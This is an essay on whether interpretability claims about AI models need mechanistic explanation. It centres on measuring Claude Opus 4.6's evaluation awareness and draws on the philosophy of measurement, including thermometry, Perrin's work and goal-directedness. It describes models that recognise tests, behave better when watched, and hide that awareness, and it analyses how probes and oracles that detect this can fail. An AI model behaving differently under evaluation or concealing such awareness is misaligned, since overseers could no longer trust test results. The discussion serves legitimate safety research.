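# Whether interpretability claims about AI representations need mechanistic explanation

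## The dispute and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and most other current AI. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but the trained network consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and nobody can tell what it has learned just by reading them. Interpretability researchers increasingly report results that bear on safety, such as that a model represents its current situation as a test or represents the answer it is giving as false. A company might delay or release a model because of such a result. It should do so only if the result is a measurement, in the rough sense that it depends on the model and not on the researchers' choices. Researchers disagree about what it takes to show that. Some want an account of the mechanism inside the network, while others would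 accept several independent methods that give the same answer.

### Two measurements of one model

METR (2026), an organisation that assesses AI models, describes evaluation awareness as a system detecting that it is in an evaluation. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

In early 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent three working days testing an early snapshot of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's scenarios cast the model as a research assistant inside an AI company and gave it chances to sabotage safety research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports the results on evaluation awareness. Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation unprompted in 2.3% of interactions, against 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. When AISI asked about a single interaction,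 Opus 4.6 recognised it as an evaluation 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Evaluation awareness therefore fell by almost four fifths between the two models if measured by unprompted mentions, but more than tripled if measured by answers to a direct question.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods AISI used in its earlier tests of a preview of Opus 4.5. For the unprompted figure, a second language model scans each transcript for any mention of testing, and people review what it flags. For the prompted figure, the testers load a finished interaction back into the model's context and ask the model whether the interaction came from an evaluation. They also use a paired version, in which they show the model a simulated interaction and a real one from AISI's own use of Anthropic's coding assistant, and ask it which is the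 evaluation.

On the paired test, where guessing gives 50%, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 72%. That gap is much smaller than the one between their recognition rates on single interactions (45.5% and 12.5%), but there is reason to trust it more. A model that answered "evaluation" to everything would score 100% on single interactions, and AISI's summary doesn't report how often the models gave that answer for real ones. Under standard signal detection theory, assuming normally distributed evidence of equal spread, the rise from 72% to 80% would by itself lift a 12.5% recognition rate to only about 22%. The rest of the rise to 45.5% would come from a greater readiness to say "evaluation". These assumptions are rough, but they show how a recognition rate can mix skill at telling tests from real interactions with willingness to call something a test.

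The unprompted figure is also hard to interpret. Souly and colleagues warn that a model often mentions that the scenario might be a test, then later reasons confidently as if everything were real. They recorded a rate of zero for OpenAI's GPT-5, but they had no access to its written reasoning, where many of the mentions would be. The rate also varies with the set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it in the earlier tests, but in 11.4% in the later tests of Opus 4.6, presumably because the scenarios or the way of counting had changed.

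Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, object to both kinds of figure. The rate of mentions could fall because a model recognises fewer tests, or because it still recognises them but no longer says so. Asking the model afterwards does not settle which, because the question changes the input. The answer shows what the model concludes once the possibility has been raised, rather than what it recognised while it worked. Donnelly and colleagues still treat the rate of mentions as a lower bound on awareness. Even that seems too strong given what Souly and colleagues saw in the transcripts, unless briefly considering a possibility counts as recognising it.

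### Capabilities, propensities and states

Which of the two figures measures evaluation awareness depends on whether it is treated as a capability, a propensity or a state. A capability is something a model can do when asked or given a reason. A propensity is something it tends to do, so it is always a rate over some range of situations. A state is a condition the model is in at a particular moment in a run.

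Souly and colleagues say that their prompted tests measure evaluation awareness as a capability. The rate of mentions measures a propensity, but only the propensity to mention tests. The two figures don't conflict, because a model can be good at recognizing tests and seldom mention them. Donnelly and colleagues want to measure awareness as a state. They write it as a function E(x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>), where x is the prompt and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is everything the model has generated before step t. The function equals 1 if awareness is active at that step and 0 otherwise. Neither of AISI's figures gives a value of E for any transcript.

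The three kinds of property also require different evidence. One clear success establishes a capability, but a failure proves little, because a better prompt might have elicited the ability. Establishing a propensity takes many runs, in situations like the ones that matter. A state may occur once and leave no trace in the output, so claims about states are the hardest to reconcile with ideas of measurement, and most of the dispute concerns them for that reason.

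Anthropic's reading of the figures shows how easy it is to slip from one sort of claim to another. Its system card describes Opus 4.6 as adept at telling tests from real use but "not consistently forthright about this awareness". That description implies that the model was sometimes aware of being tested and didn't say so. AISI's numbers are compatible with this, but equally compatible with a model that never considers whether it is being tested until somebody asks. Anthropic did, however, have further evidence from inside the network.

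### Looking inside the network

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for that token's position in the text. Activations change with the input, while the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. Researchers with access to the model can record or overwrite any activation.

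A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations. A researcher building one for evaluation awareness might record activations on prompts that announce a test and prompts that announce a real user, then fit a boundary between the two groups. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the property is decodable, even if the model never uses the information.

Researchers test whether a model uses a representation through an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's internal state that lets them see what changes downstream. Steering is an intervention that adds a chosen direction to the activations. Anthropic obtained a direction by subtracting the activations for a prompt about an ordinary conversation from those for a prompt about a simulated test, and then steered Opus 4.6 away from it. The model mentioned testing less and cooperated more with misuse. Random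 directions had much smaller effects, which is some evidence that the result depended on what the direction represents. However, three other directions that Anthropic had built to capture much the same thing also had much smaller effects, which weakens that evidence.

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another. For example, a researcher can run the model on a prompt that looks like a test and on a matched prompt that does not, then copy one activation from the first run into the second. If the second run's output becomes like the first's, that activation carries something that causes the outputs to differ.

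A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers look at the texts on which each direction is active and then try to label it. They don't need to name a property in advance, as they do with a probe.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think carries out a given behaviour. They test this claim by disabling or patching parts and checking whether the behaviour survives. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), points out that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one token. Recognition that builds up over a long transcript is much harder to trace.

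Anthropic also looked for unspoken awareness of being evaluated using an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. It sampled 50 tokens from each transcript of a rather contrived blackmail scenario, had the oracle describe the activations at those tokens, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the descriptions. If any of the 50 descriptions suggested reasoning about an evaluation, the transcript counted as aware. By this measure Opus 4.6 showed very high rates of awareness, including in transcripts that never mention it. But the counting rule is lenient. If the oracle and grader raised a false alarm on just 2% of tokens, independently, about 64% of transcripts would count as aware even if none were. Stronger evidence is that the rate fell substantially under steering, although it stayed fairly high. Donnelly and colleagues tested oracles and other detectors against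 a model with a built-in signal and found none of them reliable.

### Four positions

There are now three readings (the answer to a question, the rate of mentions, and the oracle's descriptions) but no agreement on what would make any of them an objective measurement of the state. Two answers dominate the dispute.

The **mechanism requirement** is the view that a property counts as objectively measured only when a mechanistic explanation supports the measurement. A mechanistic explanation describes how parts, their activities and their organisation produce a phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes this notion from the philosophy of science and argues that such explanations are the ultimate goal of mechanistic interpretability. The **agreement view** is that agreement among sufficiently independent measurements is enough,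 even without a known mechanism.

The mechanism requirement states a necessary condition and the agreement view a sufficient one, so they contradict each other only when independent measurements agree and nobody knows the mechanism. Defenders of the requirement can accept agreement as evidence while denying that it is enough, and those who hold the agreement view can still think a mechanism well worth having. The case of Opus 4.6 meets neither condition, since the readings diverge and nobody has a detailed account of how the model recognises a test.

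A third position is that for some safety-relevant properties, there is no objective fact to measure. People have claimed this about goal-directedness, because they think whether a system has a goal depends partly on how an observer chooses to describe it. If this is true of a given property, better instruments will not help, and agreement between instruments would show only that their makers describe things the same way.

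According to a fourth position, the right test is usefulness for a task rather than objectivity. Williams and colleagues come close to this view when they discuss how to divide a network into parts. The number of directions a sparse autoencoder yields, and how fine they are, depends on the experimenter's settings. Many researchers treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the true set. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true set, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in different research contexts.

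One can check whether a reading is useful, but it can be useful for a reason that will not last. In AISI's earlier tests, models that classified the sabotage scenarios as evaluations often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject. A detector that tracked high stakes would do well on those transcripts but go wrong on high-stakes tasks in real deployment. A defender of the usefulness position can reply that such a detector isn't useful there. That is true, but one would like to know it before deployment, and the grounds for expecting a detector to keep working are likely to be some knowledge of how it works or its agreement with detectors that work differently.

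### Two things "mechanism" can mean

The mechanism requirement is ambiguous, and many arguments for and against it depend on the ambiguity. It can refer to the instrument mechanism, which is how the measured property produces the reading, or to the target mechanism, which is how that property arises in the system and produces its behaviour. A pulse oximeter, the clip that a nurse puts on a patient's finger, works because blood that carries oxygen absorbs red and infrared light in different proportions from blood that does not. This instrument mechanism explains why the device can be trusted and why dark nail varnish can distort its readings. It does not explain why a patient is short of oxygen or what the shortage will do to her, which are questions about the target mechanism. Doctors can measure blood oxygen reliably in patients whose illness they have not yet diagnosed.

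For AISI's rate of mentions, the instrument mechanism runs from the model's recognition, through whatever makes the model verbalize it, to the scanner that flags the words. The zero for GPT-5 shows what happens when part of that path can't be observed. The target mechanism would cover which cues trigger recognition, which components combine them, and how the result affects the model's later behavior. Requiring the instrument mechanism before calling something a measurement is a modest demand, but requiring the target mechanism is a very large one that would disqualify much of medicine.

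With a probe or an oracle, the instrument's mechanism is harder to separate from the target's, because the instrument reads part of the target. Explaining why a certain direction in the activations goes with recognising a test requires knowing something about how the model recognises tests. Sometimes the definition of a property includes part of the target mechanism. Donnelly and colleagues define unverbalised evaluation awareness as an internal state that reflects recognition of a test and does not cause the model to generate words acknowledging it. A transcript cannot establish the causal part of this definition.

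Few authors hold either main view in its pure form. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) combines mechanism and usefulness by defining understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals. Williams and colleagues want mechanistic explanations, but they count behavioural experiments as part of the search for them and reject the idea that one level of description is the real one. Anthropic treats the agreement between AISI's results and its own as support for one picture of Opus 4.6, and then also intervenes on the network.

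Barez and colleagues defend the requirement in a limited form. They regard mechanistic analysis as necessary for certain jobs: finding intentions that don't show in a model's outputs, explaining how the model produces a behaviour, verifying that it lacks a capability, and giving guarantees that hold beyond the inputs tested. They think less demanding methods may be enough for other jobs, and they concede that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete and do not automatically bring control. Their example is a probe that detects deceptive reasoning. Researchers need targeted interventions to find out whether the detection is a false alarm, and a more rigorous mechanistic analysis to understand why the model deceives. In the terms used here, trusting the detection requires understanding at least some of the instrument mechanism, and explaining the deception requires understanding the target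 mechanism.

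## Objective measurement

People on every side of this dispute want objective measurements, but "objective" can mean at least three things. The first is observer agreement, where different people using the same instrument get the same reading. The second is instrument agreement, where different instruments give the same value for the same object. The third is independence, where the reading tracks a property that exists regardless of which model the observer uses.

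Realists about measurement call a property objective if it does not depend on the beliefs, conventions or methods of the people who measure it, as Eran Tal explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Measurement in Science*. Mental properties can be objective in this sense. A model's recognition that it is in a test could be too, even though the description sounds psychological.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which observers agree on a measurement that isn't independent of the instruments chosen. Some people want to know the temperature of a cup of tea but have no theory of thermal expansion. They gather some glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with a single mark on it, plus a piece of chocolate and their own hands. They dip everything in the tea and note whether each liquid passes its mark, whether the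 chocolate melts and who flinches. Five of the eight indicators respond, so they report the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Anyone watching would also have counted five. But if one of the tubes that didn't respond had held a different liquid, the figure might have been 75% for the same tea.

Hotter tea sets off more of the indicators, so the figure correlates with temperature. This correlation isn't enough, because the figure depends on the kit as much as on the tea. Voudouris and colleagues think benchmark scores have the same defect. If a language model solves 62.5% of a collection of competition maths problems, the score is little help in predicting how it would do on problems with other properties.

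### Operationalism

One response is to deny that there is any property behind the reading. The physicist Percy Bridgman came close to this in 1927. He had produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, at which every existing gauge broke down, so he had good reason to wonder what "pressure" meant where nothing could measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) sets out his answer, that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". People measure a street with a ruler and the distance to the moon with light. For Bridgman, these are strictly two concepts of length. If the two methods agree where both apply, we have only a "practical justification for retaining the same name".

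If Bridgman was right, the agreement view fails, because agreement between instruments would never be evidence of a shared property. Claude Opus 4.6's evaluation awareness fell by one of AISI's measures and rose by the other, and operationalism would remove the conflict by treating the two measures as defining different concepts. But this resolution is unconvincing because it works equally well for any two readings, including readings from a broken instrument. If an operation defines a concept, it cannot mismeasure it. Realists object that scientists would then have no reason to try to reduce error. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that operationalists could not define dispositional terms such as "soluble in water", which apply to a sugar lump that nobody ever puts in water. Bridgman later stopped claiming that operationalism was a complete theory of meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia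 of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*.

Something like operationalism survives in AI. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales that researchers choose. This is plainly true if it means only that what anyone can say about a system depends on how they tested it. Read more strongly, it is operationalism, which is hard to reconcile with Perrier's aim of letting research groups with different methods compare their results, because such comparisons make sense only if different operations can measure the same thing.

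### The thermometer's circle

If there is a property behind the reading, somebody has to show that the instrument tracks it. This is hard even for a thermometer. We infer temperature from another quantity, such as the volume of a liquid, using a law that connects the two. Testing that law means plotting volume against temperature, which requires already having measurements of temperature. Philosophers call this circularity the coordination problem.

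Hasok Chang tells the history of this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU lecture notes on the book reproduce figures for thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. When the mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. All three agreed at 0 and 100 only because their makers had calibrated them to those values at the freezing and boiling points of water, so this agreement is not evidence that any of them measured temperature accurately.

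In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc tried to find the right liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. Equal weights of water at 0 and 100 degrees should give water at 50, and the mercury thermometer came closest to reading 50. However, the calculation assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat anywhere on the scale, and nobody could check that without a trustworthy thermometer. In 1896 Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which liquid expands most uniformly until people chose one as the standard.

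By then the French physicist Victor Regnault had found a way to make progress without settling the question. In the 1840s he tested for something weaker, which he called comparability: whether thermometers of a given type agree with each other when they differ in their details. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed even when he filled them with air of different densities. The test assumes hardly any theory, only that a body has a single temperature at a time. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes comparability as a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity.

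Regnault did not establish that air expands in proportion to temperature, and his tests went up to only about 340°C, according to the NYU notes. He also relied on mercury thermometers while establishing the air thermometer. He could always have varied another detail, so at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough to proceed.

Chang calls the larger pattern epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarises it, researchers start from an imperfect position and use their results to correct it. People first trusted their sense of hot and cold, and accepted early thermometers partly because the readings roughly matched it. Later they trusted the thermometers over their hands. Similarly, William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) used the theory of heat engines to define an absolute temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. Physicists could then work out how far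 a real air thermometer departed from it.

Measuring very high temperatures was harder. The potter Josiah Wedgwood judged the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, the results were much too high, and there was no good reason to think that clay shrinks in proportion to temperature. The rival methods also relied on unproven assumptions. For example, estimating an object's temperature from how long it takes to cool requires assuming a law of cooling. According to the NYU notes, the main strength of the rival methods was that their results agreed.

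### What thermometry shows about mechanism

Regnault worked before physicists had an accepted account of what temperature is. John Waterston proposed in 1843 that temperature is proportional to mv², where m is the mass of a molecule and v its speed (NYU gives the formula), but hardly anyone noticed, and Regnault's results did not depend on it. So scientists had a good measurement of temperature before they knew the mechanism behind it. The word "objective" distinguishes Regnault's air thermometer from the tea-drinkers' chocolate. A defender of the mechanism requirement could insist that temperature was not objectively measured until molecular theory won acceptance, but would then need another word for that difference.

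The history is less clear on whether researchers must understand an instrument's mechanism. Regnault could not explain why air expands when it warms, but he knew that glass expands too, so it made sense to vary the glass. Mercury expands only about seven times as much as glass, so differences between glasses affect the reading. Air expands well over a hundred times as much as glass, so those differences hardly matter. This partial causal knowledge of the instrument fell well short of a full mechanism, but without it he would not have known which variations made the test severe.

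Thomson's improvement gave a reason to correct even thermometers that agreed with each other. The theory of heat engines behind it is very powerful, but it relates heat to work without describing the parts of anything, so it is not a mechanistic explanation as philosophers of science define it.

Comparability is necessary but not sufficient, because thermometers of one type can agree with each other and still be wrong. Water contracts as it warms from 0 to about 4°C, so water thermometers could all agree while their readings fell as the temperature rose over that range. Success with temperature also doesn't show that the same method will work for evaluation awareness. Physicists had reproducible fixed points, such as melting ice, and they knew that hot and cold bodies placed in contact end up equally warm, but nobody has anything like that yet for recognising a test.

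Regnault's question still applies to AI instruments, because researchers train most of them rather than design them. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two linear models to infer air temperature from different, partly overlapping sets of chemical sensors. The models had similar calibration, robustness to noise and errors on later data, but the gap between their outputs varied systematically with the true temperature. Žliobaitė concludes that the procedure does not yield a well-defined measurement, and that neither model can be called the valid one.

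That conclusion seems too strong for this case. The plotted disagreements are at most about 0.4 of a degree, which is smaller than either model's typical error on the later data, and one can correct a systematic gap. The problem is small compared with a water thermometer reading 26 when a mercury one reads 50. The case still shows that good accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement. Two probes for evaluation awareness could both do well on labelled test prompts but disagree on real transcripts, which have no labels to correct them with.

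### From readings to results

Tal and other philosophers have developed a model-based account of measurement that tries to explain how one can correct an instrument without knowing the answer in advance. In this account, an indication is a state of the instrument, such as the digits on a display, while a measurement outcome is a claim about the object, such as "this object has a mass of 20 ± 1 grams, with a probability of 68%". To infer an outcome from an indication, a scientist needs a model of the whole process, including the object, the instrument and the surroundings. For instance, someone measuring a length with a metal rod has to correct for the rod's expansion in warm weather.

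On this account, a probe's score on a transcript is only an indication. To reach an outcome such as "the model recognised the test", a researcher must state how often the probe gives false positives and what else it responds to, such as a high-stakes subject. Published claims about what models represent often omit this step or leave it implicit.

The account is less strict than the mechanism requirement, since a statistical model of an instrument's errors may be enough even if nobody can explain them. But agreement between instruments isn't sufficient. With enough freedom to apply corrections, one could make almost any two instruments agree, so the corrections need independent justification. The length correction is justified because physicists measure the thermal expansion of metals separately. When a researcher drops the transcripts on which a probe and a behavioural test disagree, on the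 grounds that they are unusual, the remaining agreement means very little.

Metrologists, who study measurement, also allow for definitional uncertainty, which comes from vagueness in the definition of the thing measured. A person's height changes by a centimetre or so between morning and evening, so "her height" has no exact value. We still treat height as objective and report it to the nearest centimetre.

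### The case against measuring goals

Goal-directedness is a harder case. Researchers want to know whether an AI system is pursuing an objective that nobody gave it, but Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, such a measurement shows only how well a particular modelling framework fits the system.

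The starting point is a behavioural definition from MacDermott and colleagues. A utility function U assigns a value to each outcome, and a decision D is goal-directed towards U to the extent that we can predict D well by assuming it optimises U. A mouse that wanders a maze at random scores lowest for wanting cheese, and one that always makes the uniquely best move towards the cheese scores highest.

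Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern unusual cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so a cheese-seeking mouse looks exactly like a wandering one. This is true, but it only shows that the test doesn't work under some conditions. They also point out that the calculations become intractable when two mice compete and each must reason about the other. That is a serious practical obstacle, but it is no reason to doubt that there are facts about what the mice are seeking.

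Granularity, or how specifically to describe a goal, is a more serious problem. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still go for the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow? In general, if a goal is a set of propositions {p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>n</sub>} that the agent aims to make true, it is unclear how to distinguish it from the more specific goal {p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>n+1</sub>}. Rajcic and Søgaard think this distinction is unworkable without precise definitions, which would be impractical outside toy examples.

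But experiments can answer many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions. For example, one can swap the cheese for another piece, or delay the meal, and watch what the mouse does. No finite number of experiments can distinguish every possible goal, just as Regnault could always have varied something else. This looks like definitional uncertainty, and a coarse answer would be enough for many safety purposes. In their example, it matters a great deal whether a model will try to stop its operators from getting administrator access to its server, and less which of several similar motives is behind it.

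More behavioural experiments cannot fix one version of the problem. Suppose a mouse heads for the cheese but always takes the wrong turn at one particular corner. It may want the cheese and be mistaken about the corner, or it may want the cheese only if it can avoid going the correct way. Both explanations predict every move the mouse would make, so someone who can see only its behaviour has to choose between them by convention. Finding out what the mouse believes is round the corner would help to distinguish them.

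Rajcic and Søgaard also argue from externalism that goals depend partly on the environment, so no instrument that reads only internal states can fully determine them. A mouse may be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow. An astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus whether or not she knows it. The argument seems right, but it does not make goals subjective. Weight is also objective, even though it depends on which planet an object is on. Determining it requires measuring the planet's gravity as well as the object.

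Rajcic and Søgaard's final argument is an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 linear feed-forward networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Each task used data from its own pair of Gaussian distributions (bell curves), chosen so that every network could learn its task. They trained another classifier to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once they had enough networks for reliable statistics, both linear and non-linear versions performed at chance. They infer that networks do not directly encode goals, because many different sets of weights can realise the same goal. They admit that the result might instead reflect the biases of their classifiers.

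A network's weights determine everything it does, so whatever it has learned must be in them somehow. Suppose a classifier that reads the weights can't tell which of two tasks a network was trained on. If the network can do only the task it was trained on, running it on a few examples of each will show which one it learned, so the classifier is at fault. If the network can do both, there may be no difference for the classifier to find. Neither case is evidence that a real difference between goals can't be measured. Raw weights are also hard to read because a network's hidden units can be reordered without changing its output.

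Failing to read weights does not show that activations are unreadable. Xu and Rivera, whose work Rajcic and Søgaard criticise, trained their classifiers on activations. Most researchers look for goals, beliefs and recognition of tests in activations because these, unlike weights, vary with the input. The experiment with 1,000 networks is not evidence against this work.

### Looking for goals in a language model

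Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined evidence from activations and behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move one step at a time towards a goal square on a grid, which it could see in full as text. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. There were ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and the model made ten attempts on each grid.

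The model made an optimal move every time on open grids but only 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. So far, these results are consistent with a system that is trying to reach the goal square but has difficulty with some grids.

The researchers then added a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The useless key also seemed to lower the success rate, from 75.5% to 71.4%, but with about a hundred attempts in each condition, the difference is only about four attempts and could easily be chance.

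The granularity problem arises here in deciding whether the model's goal is to reach the square or to reach the square and collect keys on the way, and it turns out to be tractable. The results suggest that the goal is mostly to reach the square, though the model also has some tendency to collect keys, which is stronger when doing so has no downside. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that this tendency comes from training data in which keys usually mean progress in a game. Although the answer is a pattern of rates instead of a single goal, it describes the model rather than the observer.

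Next they trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. Each probe received an activation and the coordinates of one square, and classified the square as agent, goal, wall or empty. A probe with a hidden layer was right up to 75.7% of the time, against 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. Even on the largest grids, the probe with a hidden layer placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average.

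The gap between the probes doesn't support Arghal and colleagues' suggestion that the model encodes its surroundings non-linearly. A linear probe adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so if the coordinates are simply appended to the activation, as their paper describes, the activation changes the score for "goal" by the same amount at every square on the grid. Such a probe could not locate the goal however the model encoded it.

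Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model's mistakes would have been correct moves on the map they had decoded from its activations, and on average 57.9% would have been. If the decoded map matches the representation of the grid that the model acts on, many of its errors come from inaccuracies in that representation rather than from a different goal.

Three things weaken this result. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often shorten the path to wherever a map places the goal, so a slightly wrong map will make some of the model's errors look correct by chance. The model's moves also fit the true grid better than the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%, averaged over grid sizes), which suggests that the model has information the probe misses. Finally, patching activations in single layers at the prompt template positions had no effect on the model's choices. The choices changed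 only when the researchers patched all layers at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or just before the model gave its answer. The probes had decoded the map from template positions, so the model may not use the map stored there.

They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next moves from its activations. With activations from just after the model finished its written reasoning, the best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy was 41.5% with activations from before the reasoning. The pre-reasoning activations were better for predicting all of the next five moves correctly, but accuracy was only 7.3%, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The activations contain some trace of a plan, but not much of one beyond the next few moves.

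Arghal and colleagues' result is evidence against the idea that internal states carry nothing relevant to goals, but it doesn't show that they measured a goal. The prompt told the model where the goal square was and asked it to go there. A model asked only to describe the grid might well encode the same square. A better test would keep the grid fixed, change the instruction, for example to avoid the square, and check whether any change in the activations predicts the change in behaviour.

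### Dispositions

Voudouris and colleagues offer a way to describe what the behavioural half of the grid study measured. They argue that capabilities and propensities are dispositions, like the fragility of a glass, and so concern what a system would do under various conditions. They write the probability of a behaviour v as p(v | π, θ), where π is the relevant features of the context and θ is those of the system. To measure a disposition, researchers hold the system fixed, vary π and record how the probability changes. The relevant features of the context are demands for a capability, such as the number of digits in a sum, and incentives for a propensity, such as signs that nobody is watching.

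To measure a disposition, a researcher must commit to hypotheses about which features of the context cause the behaviour, and must measure those features independently of the system's performance. In the grid study, size and wall density meet this condition because Arghal and colleagues fixed them before the model made a move. The fall from 100% to 66.6% as the walls get denser is therefore a small part of a measured disposition.

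Voudouris and colleagues contrast this with a common statistical method, item response theory. In its simplest form, the probability that system j succeeds on item i is

exp(θ<sub>j</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>) / (1 + exp(θ<sub>j</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>)),

where θ<sub>j</sub> is the system's ability and b<sub>i</sub> the item's difficulty. Researchers estimate both from the same table of successes and failures. A hard item is one that able systems fail, and an able system is one that passes hard items. This is the thermometer's circle again, and the estimates can shift whenever someone adds another system to the table. Still, the history of thermometry suggests that a circle like this is an acceptable place to start, provided that people go on to test and correct the estimates against something else. Voudouris and colleagues themselves note that early thermometry made progress with mistaken theories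 of heat.

They also say that none of this requires mechanistic interpretability. One can find the difficulty at which a model starts to fail without knowing why it fails. For capabilities and propensities, this is a good argument against requiring the target mechanism, and a more direct one than the analogy with temperature. It also answers much of what Rajcic and Søgaard say. How a system's behaviour changes when one swaps the cheese, delays the meal or removes the door is an objective fact, whatever framework the observer prefers, though summing up those facts as "it wants cheese" involves some convention. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves recommend studying agents in realistic simulations and looking at features such as how persistent their behaviour is, which is close to measuring dispositions.

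A disposition must have some causal basis in the system, but measuring the disposition does not show whether that basis is active at a given moment. Measuring how often a model mentions testing as scenarios become more realistic would be a great improvement on a single rate like AISI's, but it would not show whether the model recognised the test in a particular transcript.

Extrapolation is the other difficulty. Voudouris and colleagues hope to measure behaviour in safe conditions and infer what a system would do in conditions too dangerous to test, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. Engineers can do so because they know a lot about how materials fail. Wedgwood extended his scale into a range where nobody could check it, and was badly wrong. Voudouris and colleagues accept that the main scientific challenge is finding features that safe and dangerous tasks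 share. This is unusually difficult for evaluation awareness, because researchers are most interested in the condition where the model is not being tested, and they cannot create that condition in a test.

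## Agreement among independent measurements

Regnault's air thermometers agreed with each other, but they all worked in much the same way. Defenders of the agreement view rely on stronger evidence, in which methods with little in common give the same value. If each method has its own sources of error, there is no reason to expect the errors to push every reading to the same wrong value, so the agreement is better explained by the methods all measuring the same thing than by coincidence. The standard example is the French physicist Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number in the early twentieth century.

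### Perrin's thirteen methods

Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. Perrin defined that amount as the amount that, as a gas, fills the same volume as 2 grams of hydrogen at the same temperature and pressure. Nobody could count molecules, so he inferred N from quantities he could measure.

One of his methods used tiny grains suspended in a liquid. Perrin assumed that the grains behave like very large gas molecules, which means that they thin out with height as the atmosphere does. If n(h) is the concentration of grains at height h, then

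n(h) / n(0) = exp(−Nmgh / RT),

where m is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the liquid it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. Perrin could find everything in this equation except N by other means.

A second method used electrolysis, in which a current splits a dissolved compound into charged particles. Splitting the standard amount of hydrochloric acid always takes the same quantity of charge, F. If that amount yields N hydrogen particles that each carry the smallest possible charge, e, then Ne = F, so measuring e gives N. Other methods used radioactive decay and the radiation from hot bodies. Schupbach counts thirteen methods in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. Perrin's values ranged from about 6.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 7.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

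The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought that this agreement "would be miraculous" if matter did not consist of molecules and atoms (quoted in Stegenga and Menon, 2017, *Robustness and Independent Evidence*). He reasoned that when results match and none of them influences the others, they probably have a common cause, and here the obvious candidate is the existence of molecules.

The argument is especially strong because N is a number, and two methods that both get a number wrong will usually give different values. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two methods that both get it wrong always agree. Most claims about what an AI model represents answer yes-or-no questions, so agreement between two methods is weaker evidence for these claims than it was for Perrin's conclusion.

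### Van Fraassen's objection

In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, Bas van Fraassen (2008) argues that Salmon and others have misread the episode, because none of Perrin's procedures counts as measuring N unless one already assumes the kinetic theory, which describes heat and gases in terms of moving molecules. He compares this with Atwood's machine, in which two weights hang from a string over a pulley. Their acceleration is proportional to (M − m) / (M + m), so measuring it gives the ratio of their masses, but only if Newton's laws hold for the machine. Followers of Descartes, who thought Newton's masses and forces were occult qualities, would hardly have accepted the result as neutral evidence for Newton.

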